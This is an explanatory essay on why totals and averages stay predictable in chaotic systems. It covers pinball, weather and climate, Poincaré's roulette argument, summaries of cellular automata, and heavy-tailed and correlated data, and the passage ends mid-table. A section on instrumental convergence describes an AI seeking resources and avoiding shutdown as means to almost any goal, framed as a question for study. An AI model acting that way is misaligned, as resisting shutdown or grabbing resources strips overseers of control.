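# Predictable aggregates inside unpredictable systems, and goals that depend only on them

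## The question and the ideas it needs

In pinball, a player launches a ball onto a board, where it bounces between round obstacles until it drops out. Physicists use the game as a model for a wide class of systems whose details nobody can forecast for long, but whose totals and averages are much the same from one trial to the next. The atmosphere is one such system, and large human populations may be another.

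These systems have come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. If no mind can forecast their details, then perhaps even a very capable AI could never bring about some outcomes. But perhaps it would seldom need to forecast the details.

### One ball

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, simplified pinball to three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, with 5 cm of open board between each pair. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball never slows down, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

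Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart and hit a disk of radius R. Because the disk's edge is curved, the directions the surface faces at the two points of impact differ by an angle of at least d/R. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, so the outgoing paths differ by twice that angle, or at least 2d/R. The balls move apart over a distance of at least L to the next disk, so they are at least (2L/R) × d apart when they arrive. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the factor 2L/R is 5, and it applies again at every bounce.

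Start with an error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom:

| Bounces | Error has grown by | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 125 | 0.0000125 mm |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.0016 mm |
| 9 | about 2 million | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | about 244 million | 2.4 cm |

After twelve bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so one of the two balls could hit the centre of the next disk while the other misses it. This estimate understates the error, because it assumes that the player knows the ball's speed and direction perfectly, and because glancing hits spread the paths faster than the formula allows.

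Better equipment would help only a little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path becomes unpredictable at about the fourth bounce. A launcher a million times more accurate would extend the prediction by eight or nine bounces. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit on accuracy, arguing that quantum mechanics forbids a finer aim. That is probably too strict for something as heavy as a pinball, for which the uncertainty principle alone would permit much greater precision. But another ten-millionfold improvement would add only about ten bounces, even if anyone could build a board smooth enough to make use of it.

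This behaviour is called *chaos*. Tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts of details fail after a limited time, even though the ball follows simple geometric rules with no randomness. ChaosBook, a graduate textbook that opens with the same three disks, adds a second condition that the paths must keep coming back together and mixing. With only one or two disks, they would separate and never meet again. With three, the ball can go to either of two disks after every bounce, so a path of twelve bounces can take any of 4,096 routes, and a difference of an atom's width at the start is enough to change the route.

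### Ten thousand balls

Christian's *Chaotic scattering* describes the same triangle of disks, with an exit through each of its three gaps. In one example, changing the launch angle by 0.001 degrees sends the ball along an entirely different path. Suppose the player launches many balls and counts only how many leave through each gap. The triangle is symmetrical about its middle line, so every launch that ends in the left-hand gap has a mirror-image launch that ends in the right-hand gap. If the player's aim strays to the left as often as to the right, the two gaps must still get equal shares in the long run.

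If the machine is symmetrical and each launch is independent of the last, then out of 10,000 balls that leave by one side or the other, about 5,000 go left. In nineteen sessions out of twenty, the count falls between 4,900 and 5,100. A real machine is never quite symmetrical, and its share might be 46% instead of 50%. A few thousand trial games would reveal that share, which could then be used to forecast the next few thousand. Somebody leaning on the table would spoil the forecast, because a tilt pushes all the balls the same way and playing more games does not average it out.

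The length of the games is just as regular. Roughly the same fraction of the remaining balls escapes at each bounce, so the number still in play falls exponentially. For disks of radius 1 with their centres 6 apart, and a ball that moves at speed 1, ChaosBook gives the escape rate to more than thirty decimal places, beginning 0.4103. At that rate, half of the remaining balls leave about every 1.7 units of time. The calculation uses the short loops that a perfectly aimed ball could repeat forever, rather than the paths of individual balls. Three numbers taken from the shortest loops are enough to give the rate to three or four digits. Forecasts of the fraction of a large group still in play can therefore be extremely precise, even though forecasts of a single ball's path fail after a dozen or so bounces.

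Four more terms describe the move from one case to the other. The *microstate* of the day's play is the full record of every ball's exact position and direction at every moment. An *aggregate* is a quantity computed from many parts of the system, such as the share of balls that went left or the average number of bounces. The *macrostate* is a short summary made up of a few aggregates, such as "10,000 balls, 4,980 of them left, 3 bounces on average". *Coarse-graining* is the step from the record to the summary, which treats a great many different records as the same. Even if one writes down only the order of lefts and rights, the number of possible sequences for 10,000 balls has more than 3,000 digits, while there are only 10,001 possible tallies of lefts and rights.

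A coarse fact can still be hard to forecast. In pinball, "the next ball will go left" is a very coarse statement, with only three gaps to choose from, yet it depends on the finest details of the launch. Christian coloured a map of all possible launches by the gap through which each ball leaves, and the colours form stripes within stripes at every magnification. Better aim therefore helps very little. For the narrowest gaps in the study, a tenfold improvement in aim reduces the share of launches with an uncertain exit by only about a sixth, and halving that share would take aim several thousand times better. The tally is forecastable because it adds up many separate launches, none of which matters much, whereas a single exit involves no such sum, however coarsely it is described.

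### Weather and climate

Weather is what the atmosphere does at a particular place and time. Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, such as the average July temperature in Rome, the usual number of frosty nights in an Oslo winter, or how often a river floods. We can predict that London will be colder next December than in July, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon that month. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made the "butterfly effect" famous, treated these as two different kinds of prediction.

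As of 2026, forecasts of the weather on a particular day are useful for roughly nine or ten days and have usually lost their value by two weeks. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained an AI model on reconstructions of past weather and found that its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.1 days. They used a common standard, which counts a forecast of the large-scale pressure pattern as skilful while its departures from the seasonal normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) gives a limit of between one and two weeks for accurate single-valued forecasts. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, reports that the most trusted models are rarely accurate past two weeks, and that forecasters call the period from two to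 six weeks the "predictability desert".

The two-week figure is less fixed than people often assume. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates of the ultimate limit for single forecasts range from about 15 days to somewhat more than 20. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions in an AI weather model until its forecasts matched the weather that followed in 2020. With the corrected starting conditions, the forecasts stayed above the 0.6 mark for 27.5 days.

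That result does not extend how far ahead forecasters can predict in practice, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. Some of the gain also seems to come from errors in the starting conditions that happen to cancel the model's own errors. The corrections reduced ten-day error by 86% in the model that produced them, but the improvement in a different model never exceeded 21%. The experiment does suggest that forecasters with better information might one day predict large weather patterns some way past two weeks. It provides no evidence about small ones, such as individual thunderstorms, because the model's grid is too coarse to represent them.

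To see further ahead, forecasters today predict how likely each outcome is instead of predicting a single path. They do this by running a model many times from slightly different starts, much as the pinball player gave up predicting the ball's path and predicted the tally instead. Progress in the "desert" is of this kind. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, describes a machine-learning model that learns the systematic errors of existing forecasts and corrects for them.

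Throwing away detail can even improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four published versions of one AI weather model, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps stayed skilful for only 2.0, despite being trained on much more detailed information about how weather changes. This result alone could just mean that a model accumulates more of its own errors when it takes 24 times as many steps. But the researchers also ran a cleaner test on a toy model of the atmosphere, which couples 8 large, slow variables to 256 small, fast ones. Networks given every variable at every time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow ones at wider intervals.

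Their explanation is that errors grow fastest in the small, quick motions and then spread to the larger ones. A network trained on data without the small motions can still learn their average effect on the large ones, and it avoids their rapid error growth. However, AI weather models do poorly on unprecedented extremes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest the missing detail may be part of the reason.

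### Means that serve almost any goal

An *instrumentally convergent goal* is one that agents with many different final goals would have reason to pursue, because it helps achieve those final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea for advanced AI. One example is acquiring resources, meaning space, time, matter and energy. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Omohundro's reasoning, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". An AI that wanted to make paperclips would have a use for more energy, and so would one that wanted to make diamonds or help a civilization flourish. Another example is avoiding shutdown, since an AI that is switched off can no longer work towards its goal. An AI could have reason to do either without a built-in desire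 for power or fear of death. The claim applies to most goals but not all of them. For example, an AI with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects might gather only what the task needed.

This idea already involves some coarse-graining. Arbital sorts all possible plans into two bins, such as "gets more resources" and "does not", and calls a strategy convergent if, for the great majority of goals, the best plan falls into the same bin. The plans in that bin may differ in every detail. An observer who could not guess a single move of a strong chess program can still be confident that it will win. Similarly, one might foresee that an AI would seek resources without foreseeing how.

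But we could foresee what an AI would try without knowing whether it would succeed, because it has to gather those resources in a world full of chaos.

### The question in two parts

Suppose two gamblers are betting at the pinball table. One bets that between 4,800 and 5,200 of the next 10,000 side exits will be on the left. On a symmetrical table, this gambler loses about once in sixteen thousand sessions and doesn't need to know anything about any particular ball. The other bets that ball number 7,000 will go left and, however intelligent, can't get better than even odds by working on the problem the night before. The first gambler has what can be called a *coarse goal*, because whether it is achieved depends only on aggregates and not on which detailed state produced them.

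Skilled pinball players make the same choice as the first gambler. Heninger observes in the AI Impacts essay that professionals avoid the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper, steady it, and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. Their score is the total of many shots, most of them through the predictable parts of the board. The dispute over whether chaos would hold back a superintelligence centres on how far the unpredictable parts can be avoided outside pinball.

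The two questions are which aggregates stay predictable when the details are not, and which goals, in particular which instrumentally convergent ones, depend only on those aggregates.

Several kinds of evidence bear on forecasting aggregates, and they have different weaknesses. Proofs can establish exactly when details cancel, but only for systems that meet their assumptions. Researchers can rerun the same century in a climate simulation with one tiny change, which they can't do with the real atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions strongly disturb the real atmosphere, but researchers can't choose when they happen. Evidence about people comes from long official records of crimes and economic output, and from a smaller number of controlled experiments on large crowds.

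Studying goals requires different evidence. Acquiring resources seems coarse at first, since a firm that needs a certain revenue rarely cares which customers provide it. Avoiding shutdown is harder to classify because it could depend on a single decision by one engineer. Formal models of choice can test whether different goals favour the same means, and experiments on present AI systems can test whether those systems behave accordingly. Neither would settle whether gaining power takes thousands of small advances or a single lucky event. The best evidence on that question is the history of how people have gained power.

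## Proofs that details can cancel out

The pinball tally stayed near 5,000 because thousands of chance bounces to the left and right mostly canceled out. Mathematicians can prove that this must happen in certain systems, and their proofs show which features are responsible. The simplest proof explains why the air in a room doesn't all drift to one side and suffocate people on the other.

### Adding up many parts

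A line divides a box of air into a left half and a right half. Each molecule's path is chaotic and, according to *Prediction* (2010), becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Suppose that each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others.

Each molecule scores 1 if it is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The average score is ½, and every score is exactly ½ away from it, so the variance of each score, which is the average squared distance from the average, is ¼. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of molecules on the left has a variance of N/4. Its typical error, or standard deviation, is the square root of the variance, √N/2. Dividing by N gives the typical error in the share on the left, 1/(2√N).

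| Molecules in the box | Typical error in the number on the left | Typical error in the share on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 2.5 × 10²² (a litre of air) | about 80 billion | 0.0000000003 percentage points |

If a container holds 100 molecules, a 45–55 split between its left and right halves is unremarkable. The left half of a litre of air may easily have 80 billion molecules more or fewer than expected, but no ordinary instrument would detect the difference, because it is such a tiny part of the whole.

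This is the *law of large numbers*. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N (the 1/√N rule), so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many parts. *Poincaré's Odds* (Mazliak, 2012) describes how the French mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same reasoning to justify averaging repeated measurements. The average of n measurements has an expected squared error 1/n times that of a single measurement.

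However, the proof assumes the 50% chance for each molecule. If molecules follow deterministic laws, it isn't obvious where a stable probability could come from. Poincaré had an answer to this too, which he explained with a roulette wheel.

### The roulette wheel

Take a wheel with equal numbers of red and black pockets and no zero. A croupier throws the ball, which circles many times and stops. The total angle it travels decides the colour. Nobody knows how the croupier's throws vary, so let an unknown curve φ describe how likely each total angle is. Poincaré's argument then has four steps:

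1. Unroll the ball's path into a long strip of alternating red and black stretches, each of width ε. Look at one red stretch and the black one next to it. Let M be the highest value of φ over the pair and m the lowest.
2. The chance of stopping in the red stretch lies between mε and Mε, and so does the chance of stopping in the black one. The two chances therefore differ by at most (M − m)ε.
3. Add up these differences over all the pairs. The total chances of red and black differ by at most the sum of (M − m)ε.
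4. If φ hardly changes over the width of two pockets, every M − m is tiny and the sum is small. Red and black together have a chance of 1, so each must have a chance close to ½.

Suppose the wheel has 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide, and the total angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two full turns. For a curve with a single peak, the values of M − m add up to at most twice the height of the peak. The chances of red and black then differ by at most about 0.011, so the chance of red is between 49.4% and 50.6%. If the croupier is so consistent that the standard deviation is only 10 degrees, the same bound allows red any chance from 10% to 90%.

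The sensitivity that makes a single spin unpredictable also fixes the long-run frequency. A slightly harder throw changes the colour, so any ordinary spread of throws lands on red and black almost equally often. The technique is called the *method of arbitrary functions* because the shape of φ hardly matters.

Poincaré also applied it to the asteroids. An asteroid that starts at angle *b* and moves at speed *a* reaches angle *at* + *b* after time *t*. Small differences in speed build up over time, until the asteroids are spread almost evenly around the sky wherever they began. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) gives the modern version of the theorem, in which the angles approach an even spread as *t* grows, provided that the starting angles and speeds have a joint probability density. This condition rules out cases such as every asteroid having exactly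 the same speed.

No real wheel spins forever or infinitely fast. *Less is Different* (2011) points out that unlimited speed would violate relativity, but that the even split appears long before the limit. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, objects to relying on the limit at all. Human croupiers never throw above a certain speed, so what matters is how the wheel behaves at the speeds they use.

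Strevens therefore states two conditions for ordinary speeds. First, the same proportion of speeds within any small range must lead to red. Second, the croupier's speeds must be spread smoothly over such small ranges. The probability of red then equals that proportion, which is a third if a third of the wheel is red. A wheel that wobbles may break the first condition, and a croupier who has learned to hit only the "red" speeds breaks the second. The colours of successive spins can be independent even if the speeds are not. For example, a croupier who tires throws more and more softly, but the colours remain independent as long as pairs of successive speeds are also smoothly spread.

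### Rabbits and foxes

In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), Strevens extends the method to systems of many interacting parts, such as gases and ecosystems. His paper *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* gives an example in which every rabbit has a 25% chance of being eaten each month and each surviving female has two young on average. Out of 10,000 rabbits, about 7,500 survive, half of them female, and they produce about 7,500 young, so the population grows by 50% a month. By the 1/√N rule, the number eaten is within about 90 of the expected 2,500 in most months.

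Strevens himself raises a problem with the calculation. It assumes that a rabbit's chance of being eaten depends only on totals, such as the number of foxes, but that chance also seems to depend on whether there is a fox behind the nearest bush.

Where a rabbit starts affects whether it survives the next hour. Over a month, though, it has many encounters with foxes and other rabbits, and each can change where it goes next. Tiny differences at the start then decide whether it survives, much as they decide the result of a spin of the wheel. If about a quarter of the possible starts in every small neighbourhood end in death, the 25% figure holds almost wherever the rabbits begin. The interactions that make each rabbit's fate hard to predict therefore also produce the simple law. This explanation is persuasive, but it is much harder to check for a rabbit than for a wheel, whose mechanics a physicist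 can write down.

### What chaos cannot erase

Shuffling cards shows how the effect of a system's starting state can fade. Poincaré began with a pack of two cards, which a gambler leaves in order with probability p and swaps with probability q. After n shuffles, the chance that the cards are in their original order exceeds the chance that they are reversed by (p − q)ⁿ. If the gambler swaps them only one time in ten, this gap still falls to 11 percentage points after ten shuffles and to about 1 after twenty. In 1912 Poincaré published a proof for packs of any size.

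The equivalent for a physical system is *mixing*. If a system mixes, a cloud of possible microstates that starts in one small region stretches and folds until the fraction of it in any other region equals that region's share of all the microstates the system can reach. A drop of ink spreads through a glass of water in much the same way. A weaker property is *ergodicity*, where a single path, over a long enough time, spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size. A clock hand that jumps by the same irrational fraction of a circle at every tick is ergodic, since it visits all parts of the dial evenly. But it doesn't mix, because two such hands that start close together stay close together.

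Shuffling a pack does not change which cards it contains. Likewise, the molecules in a sealed and insulated box can never reach a state with a different total energy. After thorough mixing, the only facts about the starting state that still help with forecasting are those that the motion cannot change. For a gas, these are the number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box. In a simple gas such as helium, the pressure is two-thirds of the energy of motion per unit of volume, whichever microstate the gas started in.

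*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using a ring of black and white cells. At each step, a cell turns black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black, and white otherwise. The pattern soon looks disordered. But each cell contributes to exactly three cells of the next pattern, so whether the number of black cells is odd or even never changes. This one bit of information can be predicted at every later step from its starting value, without knowing anything else about the pattern.

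Mathematicians have proved mixing for only a few idealised systems, including a ball that bounces among fixed round obstacles on a closed table. Mixing can also take impractically long, and until it is complete, other slowly changing features of the starting state still matter. Because the atmosphere keeps gaining energy from sunlight and losing heat to space, a climate forecast must rest on those outside conditions instead of on a fixed total energy.

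Poincaré also proved that a closed system will, from almost every starting state, eventually return close to where it began. So in principle, all the air will one day be back in the left half of the box. For 100 molecules, the chance that all of them are there at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰. If the molecules took a new random arrangement a trillion times a second, the average wait would be about 40 billion years.

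### Reasoning backwards from reproducible results

In *Macroscopic Prediction* (1985), the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that if a large-scale result is reproducible, the details that were not reproduced must be irrelevant to it. Suppose several chemists each heat a litre of gas by ten degrees and measure the same rise in pressure. They all controlled the volume and the temperature, but none of them controlled the positions of the 10²² molecules, which were different every time, so those positions must be irrelevant to the rise.

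This argument is hard to dispute, and it needs no theory of how molecules move. But it applies only after somebody has found a result to be reproducible, so we can't use it to predict which results will be. Jaynes gave the economy as a case where we understand the parts fairly well but the behaviour of the whole still bewilders us. The argument also covers only details that varied between trials. If every trial took place under the same gravity, their agreement doesn't show that gravity is irrelevant. Nor does the argument cover arrangements that never come up by chance but that somebody might create on purpose.

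Jaynes paired this principle with a much more controversial method of prediction, *maximum entropy*. Entropy here measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the method is to choose the set with the highest entropy that fits the known averages. If all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, maximum entropy gives probabilities that rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six.

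But a die that shows only fours and fives also averages 4.5. Why should anyone prefer the smooth answer? The online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) collects several objections:

- The method always yields probabilities from one mathematical family, in which they change exponentially with the quantity whose average is known. Many real distributions have other shapes.
- No rule of logic requires the expected value to equal the observed average. The philosopher Jos Uffink showed how much depends on this choice. It goes badly wrong for some models of random networks, which produce two very different kinds of network and almost never anything in between. Maximum entropy can match the average perfectly with a model that would hardly ever produce the network actually observed.
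- The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that the method conflicts with the standard rules for updating probabilities on evidence.
- A statistician usually has every individual measurement. Keeping only the averages assumes that nothing else in the data matters, and that may be false.

The notebook also explains why the method succeeds in physics. If you repeatedly rolled a fair die a million times and kept only the runs that averaged 4.5, almost all of those rare runs would have face frequencies very close to the maximum-entropy answer, because vastly more sequences of rolls produce those frequencies than any others with the same average. So the method is a quick way to do a calculation that the law of large numbers already justifies. It adds no separate reason to expect aggregates to be predictable, and the objections to it don't affect Jaynes's point about reproducible results.

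### When a summary is enough

The arguments so far concern averages and long-run frequencies. A more general property, *closure*, applies to any summary. Let f(state) be a summary of a system's full state, such as the number of molecules on the left. The summary is closed if

P(f(next) | full state) = P(f(next) | f(state)).

In words, knowing every detail gives no better forecast of the summary's next value than knowing only its present value. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has based an explanation of convergent goals on related ideas about summaries.

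A small example is a *Markov chain*, a system in which the chances for tomorrow depend only on today's state. In two imaginary towns, each day is dry, drizzly or very wet, and the towns differ only in the chances for the day after a very wet one.

| Today | Dry tomorrow | Drizzle tomorrow | Downpour tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (both towns) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Drizzle (both towns) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
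| Downpour in Ashby | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Downpour in Barton | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose we record only whether each day is dry or wet. In Ashby this summary is closed, because the chance of a dry day after a wet one is 40% whether the rain was light or heavy. It is not closed in Barton, where the chance is 40% after drizzle but only 10% after a downpour. A Barton forecaster who has only the dry-or-wet record would therefore do better by looking further back than the latest day. The chance of a dry day is 30% after the first wet day of a spell, but it falls to about 17% after a long wet spell, because long spells are mostly downpours.

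*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) states the general test. Any two detailed states with the same summary must have the same total chance of moving to each possible value of the summary. If the test fails, no single rule for the summary can be right for every starting state.

A rule can still be right on average. In the long run, 22.5% of Barton's wet days are followed by dry ones, and a forecaster could use that figure for years. But if somebody found a way to turn downpours into drizzle, the figure would rise towards 40%. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes this point in general terms: a summary that is closed while people only observe a system may stop being closed when they intervene in it. This matters a great deal for an agent with a coarse goal, because such an agent intervenes in the system.

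Rosas and colleagues show that if details add nothing to predictions of a summary, they also add nothing to control over it. *Emergence* (2025) compares this kind of control to changing a computer's software, which reliably changes what the hardware does whatever its individual electrons are doing. This result holds only if the description of the full state includes everything relevant and the same probabilities still apply after someone intervenes. In Ashby, the dry-or-wet rule would still hold if the mix of drizzle and downpours changed, but not if a machine altered the odds in the table.

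The box of gas passes the test in a standard model devised by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. At each step, one of n molecules is picked at random and moved to the other half with probability q. If z molecules are on the left, the chance of losing one is qz/n and the chance of gaining one is q(n − z)/n. Neither depends on *which* molecules are on the left. Someone who wants a certain future count and knows the current one would therefore gain no extra control from knowing every molecule's position. Rosas and colleagues describe a similar simplification in simulations of refugees. Under certain conditions, a program can track the number of people in each camp instead of each individual, and the computation required then depends mainly on the number of places.

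Tracking only a count can save an enormous amount of computation. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, considers an observer who gets noisy readings of 40 molecules and updates the probability of every possible arrangement after each reading. One update would take a supercomputer about fourteen days. With 50 molecules, it would take about forty thousand years. Updating only the probabilities for the count takes a few millionths of a billionth of a second in either case. However, the observer also reduces the noisy readings to a count, which loses some information about the true number.

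Rosas attributes closure in the gas to a symmetry in which swapping any two molecules leaves the rules of motion unchanged. He proves that such symmetries always produce closed summaries, though some closed summaries arise without them. He also tested the idea on small neural networks that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on the symmetries, such as which letter it is regardless of orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random summaries of the same size.

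Few real systems are likely to meet the standard of exact closure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) instead measures the "defect", or how far the summary's own rule departs from what the details produce. A summary with a small defect can still be useful. Even a closed summary can be impossible to forecast. A series of fair coin tosses is perfectly closed, because no detail of past tosses helps to predict the next one, but the next toss is still unpredictable.

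### Simple rules with no shortcuts

Some *cellular automata* are a harder test, because their details seem to allow no shortcut. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules produce such intricate patterns that the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find the millionth step without, in effect, working through the 999,999 before it. He called this *computational irreducibility* and suggested that it explains why complex systems in nature are so hard to model.

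In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such systems might still have predictable summaries. They grouped the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks of N and looked for a way to replace each block with a single cell, so that the new cells followed a simple rule of their own. They required that, for every possible starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the simple rule for one step.

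They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class of complexity. In rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, they grouped cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. Long black stretches in this automaton lose one cell from each end at every step, and new ones never form. The summary therefore exactly follows a very simple rule in which black regions steadily shrink. Changing one small detail of the starting row can alter the pattern over an ever-wider area, without limit, and still leave the summary unchanged.

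The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, however. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. One of their summaries for it marks a block of five cells as black only if its cells are white-black-white-black-white. Rule 110 never creates that pattern, so after the start the summary is always white everywhere. The forecast is perfect but useless, and the physicists themselves call it trivial. Their other summaries of rule 110 merge only a minority of the possible blocks and keep most of the complexity.

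Other summaries do contain useful information. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is free. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with one of three values, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. These values follow a rule of their own, so we can forecast the jams without tracking each car.

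They found no summary for the other 16 rules, but suspected that this was only for lack of computing power, and argued that almost every automaton has an exact summary at a large enough scale. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search for cases where one of the 256 rules summarises another. The original search had stopped at blocks of four cells. Trying every possible summary for blocks of seven would have taken about 10²⁷ years, but their method needed only an ordinary laptop. They found 56 new cases with blocks of five or six cells, and none with seven. Nobody yet knows how to prove that such a list is complete.

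The automata show that a system with irreducible details can still have a predictable summary, but not that the summary somebody wants to forecast will be predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for any summary that worked, whereas an agent with a goal has to forecast the quantities its goal depends on.

### What the proofs assume

For totals and averages, the guarantee assumes that the system has many parts, that they depend on one another only weakly, and that no single part has much influence on the result. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, bounds the error when the parts are independent. If N independent contributions each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). For a million contributions, the chance that the average is off by more than 0.005 is less than one in 10²¹.

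The parts don't have to be perfectly independent. If the million contributions come in groups of 100 that always move together, they behave like 10,000 independent ones, and the typical error is ten times larger but still small. The limit on each part's influence matters as much as independence. One of N molecules can change the share on the left by only 1/N, and a single spin can change a casino's tally of reds by only one.

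When the other proofs are used to forecast a total, they need these assumptions as well as their own. Poincaré's argument gives red a chance of one half on each spin, but forecasting the evening's total also requires many spins that are nearly independent. Mixing removes the influence of a gas's starting state, but the pressure is steady only because an immense number of molecules strike the walls, each with a tiny effect. An exact summary of an automaton doesn't need these assumptions, because it involves no averaging and holds for every starting row. In the other cases, the guarantee can fail if a few parts dominate the total, a shock hits many parts at once, or the system is near a critical point.

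## Proofs of when details do not cancel: heavy tails, correlation and critical points

Suppose a thousand people in a hall own $100,000 each on average. If a billionaire walks in, the average rises to about $1.1 million, although nobody else is any richer. If the tallest person alive walks in, the average height changes by less than a millimetre. By the 1/√N rule, the average height of many people is very steady because no single person can change it much, but their average wealth is far less steady.

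### A few parts that dominate the total

Wealth has a *heavy tail*, which means extreme values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible value is 1, the chance that a value exceeds x is 1/x^α, where α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, one value in a hundred exceeds about 22, and one in a million exceeds 10,000.

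Heavy tails can slow the convergence of an average. Out of N values, about N/x^α exceed x, so the largest is typically near the x where this count equals 1, which is N^(1/α). It therefore contributes about N^(1/α)/N = N^(1/α − 1) to the average. If α is between 1 and 2, this contribution shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, and the typical error of the average shrinks at the same rate as the contribution. With α = 1.5, the error is proportional to 1/N^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data instead of the usual hundred times.

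| Tail exponent α | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|
| Above 2 (ordinary rule) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.14 | about 140 million times as much |

An exponent of about 1.14 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates that an average from such a distribution needs over a billion more observations to be as reliable as one from a bell curve. Even when the exponent α is above 2, the ordinary rule can take many observations to apply. With α = 3, it takes 543 observations to match the reliability of 30 from a bell curve.

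When α is 1 or less, more data does not make the average settle. The theoretical average is infinite, and the observed average tends to keep climbing because sooner or later a new value dwarfs all the earlier ones.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) that sharing losses, as insurance does, can raise everyone's chance of a large loss. Suppose two people each face a loss of at least $1,000 that follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10,000. If they split their losses equally, each person's chance rises to about 11.5%. Splitting halves the size of each loss but exposes each person to twice as many, and with such a heavy tail the extra exposure matters more. The same holds for every threshold above the minimum loss and for any number of people. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) contrasts this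 with independent losses that have a finite average, where sharing makes each person's loss less spread out. Mathematicians have since extended the result to several other families of distributions, listed in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026).

The conclusion reverses for gains. If the profits of research projects have such a heavy tail, spreading a budget over many projects raises the chance of exceeding any given return.

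Real losses have a cap, since nobody can lose more than the world contains, but a distant cap helps little in estimating the average. With α = 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the average about ten times larger, so the estimate depends mainly on a guess about the cap and hardly at all on the data.

Some aggregates stay predictable despite heavy tails. The *share* of losses above $10,000 follows the 1/√N rule for any α, because each loss counts as either 0 or 1. An investor who needs 50 of 1,000 ventures to succeed can therefore rely on averaging and plan with some confidence. Needing a certain total profit is also a coarse goal, but an investor with that goal can't rely on averaging, because the total may depend on a single venture.

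### Parts that move together

Averaging can also fail when no part is unusually large. Suppose there are N similar parts, each with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the average follows in three steps:

1. The variance of a sum is the variance of every part plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here the covariance of each pair is ρσ².
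2. There are N parts and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the sum has a variance of Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².
3. Dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². The result is

Var(mean) = σ²/N + ρσ²(N − 1)/N.

As N grows, σ²/N vanishes, but the other term approaches ρσ² and stays there. With ρ = 0.01, adding more parts soon becomes almost useless:

| Number of parts | Number of independent parts that would be equally reliable |
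|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 100 |

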